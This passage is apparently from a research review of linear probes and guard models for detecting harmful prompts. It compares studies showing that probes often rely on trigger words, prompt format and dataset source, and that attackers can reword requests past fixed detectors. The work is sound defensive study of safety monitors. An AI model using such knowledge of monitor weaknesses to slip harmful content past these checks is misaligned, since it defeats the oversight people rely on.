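Safety training gives at most a 1-point lead here, which is within sampling error for 1,700 test examples. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the general model needed fewer examples on both tasks, even though specialised hidden states should help most when labels are scarce. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which claims that special-purpose models need "even fewer examples" to pass GPT-4o. The exact counts depend on which examples were in each small training sample, so they are better read as showing no advantage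 for the specialised models than as showing a disadvantage.

The models in the table all have different backbones, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen differs from Llama Guard in much more than safety training. The unsafe-prompt task was also too easy. Every model scored 95 or 96, which left little room for better hidden states to improve the result. All the unsafe prompts came from one collection and all the safe ones from a separate collection of real chatbot conversations, so a probe could do well by recognising the source.

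Probes on middle layers usually outperformed probes on the last layer, as Jiao and colleagues found for SIREN. Probing the special-purpose models also worked better than using their own labels. The probe on Llama Guard 3 1B needed only 15 examples to outperform the model's own labels, which again suggests that the guard's threshold or definition of harm fitted the data badly.

### Which layer separates safe from unsafe

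Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked at the layers of eight general models, four encoders and four generative models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed

w = S⁻¹(h̄₁ − h̄₀)

where h̄₁ and h̄₀ are the average hidden states of unsafe and safe prompts, and S describes how the states vary within each group. Dividing by S reduces the weight of entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to safety. They picked the layer where this direction gave the highest AUROC on 100 validation prompts, then trained a linear probe there with 500 labelled examples.

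Their main benchmark, PolyGuard, covers rules in areas such as finance, law and education. It is unrelated to the guard model of the same name. They also used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written hate speech, mostly without slurs, and a set of prompt injections. The table gives AUROC on test data. Layer 0 is the input to the network, before any information has passed between tokens.

| Test | BERT, layer 0 | BERT, highest layer score | Llama 3.2 3B, highest layer score |
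|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Social media | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ToxiGen | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

BERT's layer 0 does almost as well as any later layer on the first four tests. The vector there is presumably an average over the tokens, since a single token's vector at layer 0 contains no information about the other tokens and could not separate the prompts so well. Such an average records which words occur but little about how they combine. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to solve these tests, and later layers or safety training could add little. ToxiGen is the exception, which makes it a better test for comparing models.

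The encoders built for sentence similarity lose accuracy in their final layers, while BERT loses very little. On social media prompts, UAE-Large falls from 0.92 in its middle layers to 0.85 in its last, and BGE-base from 0.91 to 0.83. Training for sentence similarity seems to have made the final layers less useful for detecting harmful content, much as work on neural collapse would predict. Comparing only last layers would again overstate the benefit of safety training.

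Ermellino and colleagues also compared their probes with released guards. Even the BERT probe beat Granite Guardian, a guard with 5 billion parameters, in 11 of 12 policy categories. However, the probes were trained on 500 examples from each category, while the guards ran as released. ShieldGemma's F1 was zero in finance, law and regulation, which reflects its policy and threshold more than its hidden states. On ToxiGen, Llama Guard 3 1B had the best F1 of any guard, at 67, but about half of ToxiGen is toxic, so flagging every text would give the same score. The study doesn't probe the hidden states of any guard.

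They also trained a separate probe for each of 16 other languages, using 200 prompts per language. With Llama 3.2 3B and logistic regression, F1 ranged from 75 in Arabic to 84 in German. BERT, which was pretrained on English, scored between 60 and 74, and its Thai score fell from 74 to 53 with a different type of linear probe. Because each language had its own training data, these results don't measure transfer between languages, which *OMNIGUARD* did test.

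A further experiment claims to show that the direction plays a causal role. Ermellino and colleagues moved the hidden states of unsafe prompts along the probe's own weights and found that nearly all of them became "safe". But they fed the altered states back to the probe and not to the language model. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the new score is

w·(h − αŵ) + b = (w·h + b) − α‖w‖

which must fall as α grows, whatever h represents. A random direction has little effect because it is almost at right angles to w. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of a linear probe, and leaves open whether the model uses this direction for anything.

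### A fine-tuned encoder as a data filter

Small encoders are still useful when running a large model over all the text would take too much compute. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) needed harm scores for 600 billion tokens of web text for training a language model. They had a GPT-4 model rate samples from 0 to 5, then fine-tuned a sentence encoder from the GTE family on 10,000 of these ratings.

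Maini and colleagues scored text with both the encoder and Qwen 2.5-7B, a general model they prompted to rate the same text, and kept the higher of the two scores. The combination catches a harmful page if either detector flags it, but it also includes every false alarm from either one. That suits a filter that prioritizes recall, particularly since the researchers rewrote much of the flagged text to add context instead of throwing it away.

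Judging by its name, the classifier they released comes from gte-large-en-v1.5, one of the four encoders in Ermellino and colleagues' study. Researchers could probe the classifier and the original encoder in the same way and compare them on ToxiGen, where word choice alone isn't enough to identify harmful text. This could be a much cleaner test than any comparison of finished detectors.

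## Tests of whether probes detect harm or something that accompanies it

A probe can separate harmful from harmless text almost perfectly without detecting harm, because in most datasets the two also differ in wording, format and source. When researchers remove those differences, some probes fail almost completely. Other probes, trained on more varied or better-matched data, still detect something beyond wording, but they flag many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. None of this work probes the hidden states of a reward model or a guard model, but it shows which controls a comparison involving those models would need.

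### Near-perfect probes on unfamiliar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on up to 500 prompts from a harmful dataset and up to 500 from an ordinary one. Each probe was a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and its input was the final token's hidden state from the last layer of a chat model. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate.

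They then tested the probes on unseen datasets. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Here are the results for two of the seven models, with the accuracies on unseen data converted to the share of prompts flagged.

| Probed model | Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (wrongly) |
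|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Some of this drop could come from a badly placed threshold, since a probe that gives all unfamiliar prompts lower scores will flag few of them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

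The format of the prompts may explain this. The harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions, so a probe could do very well in training by treating questions as harmful. It would then classify most HarmBench and AdvBench requests as harmless, because they are phrased as instructions. Wang, Wei and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They did test whether words alone are enough to separate the training datasets. Their comparison was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gives a prompt the score

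log(P / Q) + Σ n_w · log(p_w / q_w)

where P and Q are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the prompt, and p_w and q_w are the word's frequencies in harmful and harmless training prompts. If "hack" were 20 times as frequent in the harmful prompts, each use would add about 3.0 to the score. Word order doesn't matter, though some versions counted sequences of two or three words. On familiar data, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

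High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects more than words. The probes may still have relied on something else, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

### Harmless text in a harmful format

In a second, more direct test of the probes, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these cleaned prompts to change their structure. The probes in the table were trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and every prompt counted here is harmless.

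| Probed model | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes flagged 63–92% of the cleaned prompts across four sources of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless training prompts. They also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words used in harmless ways. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

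That conclusion is well supported for these probes, but little in their training data would have led them to learn anything else. Every training prompt in AdvBench's format was harmful, and the researchers didn't retrain the probes with cleaned prompts among the harmless examples. They also paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that classified all unfamiliar text as harmless would do as well on the paraphrases as one that could tell harmless content from harmful.

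A better-trained probe could probably have found the information about harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the chat models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers didn't ask about the cleaned prompts, which would have been a harder test.

Chat training made little difference to the probes. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca caught 46.7% of AdvBench on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 41.7% on the chat version. The figures were 45.7% and 43.4% for Qwen 2.5 14B, and 33.1% and 34.2% for Gemma 3 4B. Only Gemma did better on the chat version, although the paper describes chat models as marginally better on unseen data.

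### Probes with better training data

Some probes do much better on HarmBench. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix, using token-averaged states from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. It caught 99% of the same kind of HarmBench requests, while the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught between 0% and 30.5%. WildGuardMix has tens of thousands of varied prompts, including harmless ones written to look like attacks, so a probe can't separate its classes by format alone. The two studies also differ in layer and pooling, but the training data seem the most likely reason for the large gap. SIREN, which was trained on seven datasets, likewise still outperformed Llama Guard on reasoning text it had not seen.

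Oldfield and colleagues also tried a more flexible classifier. It adds higher powers to the linear probe's score:

s = w₀ + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + …

where z is the averaged hidden state, the uᵣ are learned directions, the λᵣ are learned weights, and the terms continue up to the fifth power. The squared terms contain products of entries, so this classifier could represent an interaction such as the one between danger and compliance. On WildGuardMix's own test set, it beat the linear probe by 1.6 points of F1 at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. With each model's layer chosen on validation data, its lead was at most 1.4 points on any of four models.

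On two other datasets, both classifiers had high recall but low precision.

| Test data | Classifier | Recall | Precision | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7% | 32.8% | 12.5% |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2% | 44.4% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation data | Linear | 85.4% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI moderation data | Polynomial | 90.0% | 56.0% | 32.0% |

Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, their probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, but ToxicChat's annotators considered the request acceptable. But on ToxicChat, the rarity of toxic prompts lowers precision at least as much. If toxic and harmless prompts were equally common, the linear probe would have a precision of 86% at the same recall and false-positive rate. The probes failed more clearly on the moderation data, where they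 flagged about a third of the harmless texts.

Even a change of annotator within one dataset can lower a probe's F1 substantially. At layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe's F1 was 97.8 on held-out training examples from WildGuardMix and 88.0 on the official test set. GPT-4 supplied many of the training labels and people labelled the test set, which may account for much of the gap.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports good transfer from far less data. He fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts on each of 12 small models. The directions also separated two other sets of harmful requests from Alpaca prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. Before fitting, he removed the punctuation at the end of each prompt. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop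 and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a classifier that checked only the last character had an AUROC above 0.99.

Other differences in format probably remained. For all three sources of harmful requests, XSTest's safe prompts were easier to tell from the harmful requests than Alpaca's were, even though XSTest's contain alarming words that should make them harder to tell apart. AdvBench's AUROC, for instance, was 0.998 against XSTest and 0.992 against Alpaca. XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of instructions, so the direction may have relied partly on that difference. The evaluation didn't include XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which closely match the safe ones and would have been a better test.

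### How an untrained network can score well

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, so it is a useful check on a dataset. Maruyama and Pace ran this check in an exploratory report posted on a forum, using 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of the language model Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they averaged the layer 15 hidden states separately for harmful BeaverTails prompts and for Alpaca prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

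AUROC was already very high near the start of training, for all seven kinds of harm they tested. Maruyama and Pace suspect that the probe was separating the prompts by a small set of telltale words. A random network allows this because it gives every word its own random but fixed vector e_w. If a prompt has T words and word w occurs n_w times, the average vector is

x̄ = Σ (n_w / T) · e_w

and a probe with weights v gives the score

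v·x̄ = Σ (n_w / T) · (v·e_w)

This is a weighted word count, with weight v·e_w for each word w. Later layers change the vectors, but each layer adds its output to its input, which preserves much of the information about words.

To check their suspicion, Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. For some kinds of harm, AUROC early in training fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed near the maximum even at the start of training, so the paraphrasing must have left other cues in place.

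They also used the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security* as the harmless class and the original harmful prompts as the harmful class. AUROC then started near chance and mostly rose during training. With the paraphrased versions, AUROC was again high early in training, because only the harmless prompts had been paraphrased, so the two classes differed in sentence structure.

The rise on the cleaned prompts suggests that training adds information about harm. It also qualifies the earlier finding that probes flag most cleaned prompts. A probe can score both versions of a prompt above its threshold and still score the harmful version higher, and AUROC measures that difference in ranking.

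Very high scores on an easy test also hide differences between models. Suppose a shortcut separates the two classes by 3.3 standard deviations, and a model's representation of harm separates them by h standard deviations, independently of the shortcut. If the scores follow bell curves, the best linear probe has

AUROC = Φ( √(3.3² + h²) / √2 )

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a value. Take a general model with h = 1 and a guard with h = 2. Without the shortcut, their AUROCs would be 0.76 and 0.92. With it, they are 0.993 and 0.997, so a gap of 0.16 shrinks to 0.004. A benchmark like this could make a much better guard look no better than its backbone.

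Recall at a low false-positive rate shows such differences more clearly. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions by two methods, with average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982. At thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the directions caught 70.6% and 79.7% of the harmful ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a probe trained on such examples may be detecting the coming refusal rather than harm. Telling the two apart requires cases where the model makes a mistake, such as answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

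The developers of Latent Guard, a detector that uses a chat model's own hidden states, examined such cases. They found that hidden states at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful. Hidden states at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and what researchers usually call the refusal direction at the second.

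The researchers then gave the model a harmless request followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and added each direction to the model's hidden states as it processed this prompt. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The first result is more informative because a refusal can also naturally begin with "No".

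Llorente-Saguer tested models whose refusal direction had been deleted from their weights. Harmful prompts were as easy to detect in these as in the ordinary chat models, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. So a probe on a general chat model can detect harmful prompts without the refusal mechanism. The hidden states of reward models that learned to prefer refusals could likewise contain a separate signal for harm, though nobody seems to have looked for one.

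He also found that the direction depends on how the hidden states are pooled. One method took the largest value of each entry across the prompt's tokens, and another used only the last token. The resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each detected harmful prompts well. The angle between two models' directions is therefore hard to interpret unless both were found with the same pooling method, and even then it doesn't show which model separates harm better.

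Whether Latent Guard or Llama Guard 3 performs better depends on the test. Latent Guard's developers report that Latent Guard, using Qwen2, was 75% accurate on harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On Llorente-Saguer's undisguised prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate and Latent Guard caught 57.6%.

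### Matched wording and successor models

XSTest's paired prompts can limit the influence of words in both training and testing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained this way on four base models. Each test used a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person, and neither type appeared in that probe's training data. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, so they were detecting more than the words.

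Much of that advantage disappeared on new data from OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The same text classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 there, and the four probes had 0.669, 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The probes seem to detect a mixture of harm and the appearance of harm.

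Thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

Probes transferred much better to new models than to new data. Applying the base model's probe to its distilled or instruction-tuned successor changed AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts rotated in the successors, but directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation. The rotation is therefore not evidence that later training specifically changed how the models represent harm.

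Later training may also have made harm slightly easier to detect, though the evidence is weak. A probe trained on the successor itself had a higher AUROC on XSTest than one trained on the base model in all eight comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.052. But the tests share most of their training prompts, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Probes can also fail to transfer between models. In Llorente-Saguer's study, chat training rotated the direction used to detect harmful prompts in a small Gemma 3 model by 73 degrees. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model, while a newly fitted direction detected 75.1%. A probe trained on a reward model's backbone might fail on the reward model for the same reason, so researchers should also train a new probe before concluding that reward training destroyed the information.

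### A fine-tuned monitor with the same labels

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes and fine-tuned a classifier on prompts and responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The probes used layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the classifier started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study tested them on classifying new responses written by the 32-billion-parameter model, and also included a released 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

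| Detector | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 95.4% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuned 7B classifier | 0.995 | 98.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8% | 5.6% |

The last two columns use thresholds chosen to flag 5% of harmless responses in a separate calibration set. The guard and the fine-tuned classifier came close to that target, but the averaging probe flagged nearly four times as many as intended.

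Fine-tuning a smaller model therefore worked better than probing a larger one, and this time the probes had no advantage from familiar labels. This supports specialised training, but it doesn't show whether the improvement lies in the fine-tuned models' hidden states, because Guan and colleagues used those models' outputs and didn't train probes on the states.

They also scored responses as the model wrote them. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, with a median first alarm 3.4% of the way through the response. The best probe, which used a rolling window of tokens, caught 91.3%, with a median first alarm at 14.3%. The probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses, and Qwen3Guard on 5.8%. An alarm as early as 3.4% may be a reaction to the request, or to an opening phrase that signals compliance, since little of the harmful content can have appeared by then. Testing harmless answers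 to the same requests would help show whether the alarms depend on harmful content.

### Controls for comparing reward models, guards and general models

These results suggest four controls for a comparison of a reward model, a guard and their shared backbone.

- A word-count baseline. Researchers should train a text-only classifier on the same examples as the probes. It gives the same result whichever model they probe, so it can't change the models' ranking, but it shows how much room the test leaves for better hidden states. XSTest leaves plenty, while AdvBench against Alpaca leaves almost none.
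- An untrained network. A copy of the backbone with random weights, probed at the same layers with the same pooling, should reveal cues in sentence structure that single words miss. If it scores close to the trained models, the dataset is too easy.
- Matched pairs. Requests should come in safe and dangerous versions with nearly the same wording, and each should have one response that complies and one that refuses.
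- Whole datasets held out. The datasets in the transfer test should be new to the probe and, where possible, to the reward model and the guard as well.

The matched pairs give four equally common kinds of example, of which only compliance with a dangerous request is harmful. A single AUROC over all four would be misleading, because a probe that detected only compliance or only dangerous requests would score 0.83. Researchers should therefore also measure AUROC among the complying responses alone and among the responses to dangerous requests alone, where these two probes would respectively score 0.5.

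Holding out whole datasets matters especially for the specialised models, because fine-tuning can make both harm and shortcuts easier to detect. If most safe responses in a guard's training data are refusals, its hidden states may come to separate refusals cleanly from other text. A probe would then score higher on the guard than on the backbone in any test where most safe responses are refusals, even if the guard represented harm no better.

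Researchers should report both AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate on held-out data. To evaluate a working detector, they should also choose the threshold in advance and report how many harmless texts it actually flags, since the probes of Guan and colleagues did worst on this measure.

### When a shortcut may be good enough

A developer who only wants to block harmful messages may not care why a detector works. Trigger words and familiar phrasing accompany harm, so they can be useful as long as new messages resemble the training data.

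Guan and colleagues tested a probe on a 14-billion-parameter chat model that had lost much of its safety training after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Two standard jailbreaks succeeded against the model 50.0% of the time on average. Blocking the responses that the probe flagged reduced this to 4.2%, while the refusal rate on safe requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe would have been useful here whether it detected harm itself or something that accompanies it.

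But the jailbreaks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Shortcuts also cause errors when nobody is attacking, as the false alarms on OR-Bench show. Most of the wrongly flagged requests would come from people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons.

Shortcuts also weaken the case for using a specialised model's hidden states. If a developer's traffic is so predictable that trigger words are enough to detect harmful content, a word-count classifier may suffice, and it would cost far less to run than a reward model or a guard model.
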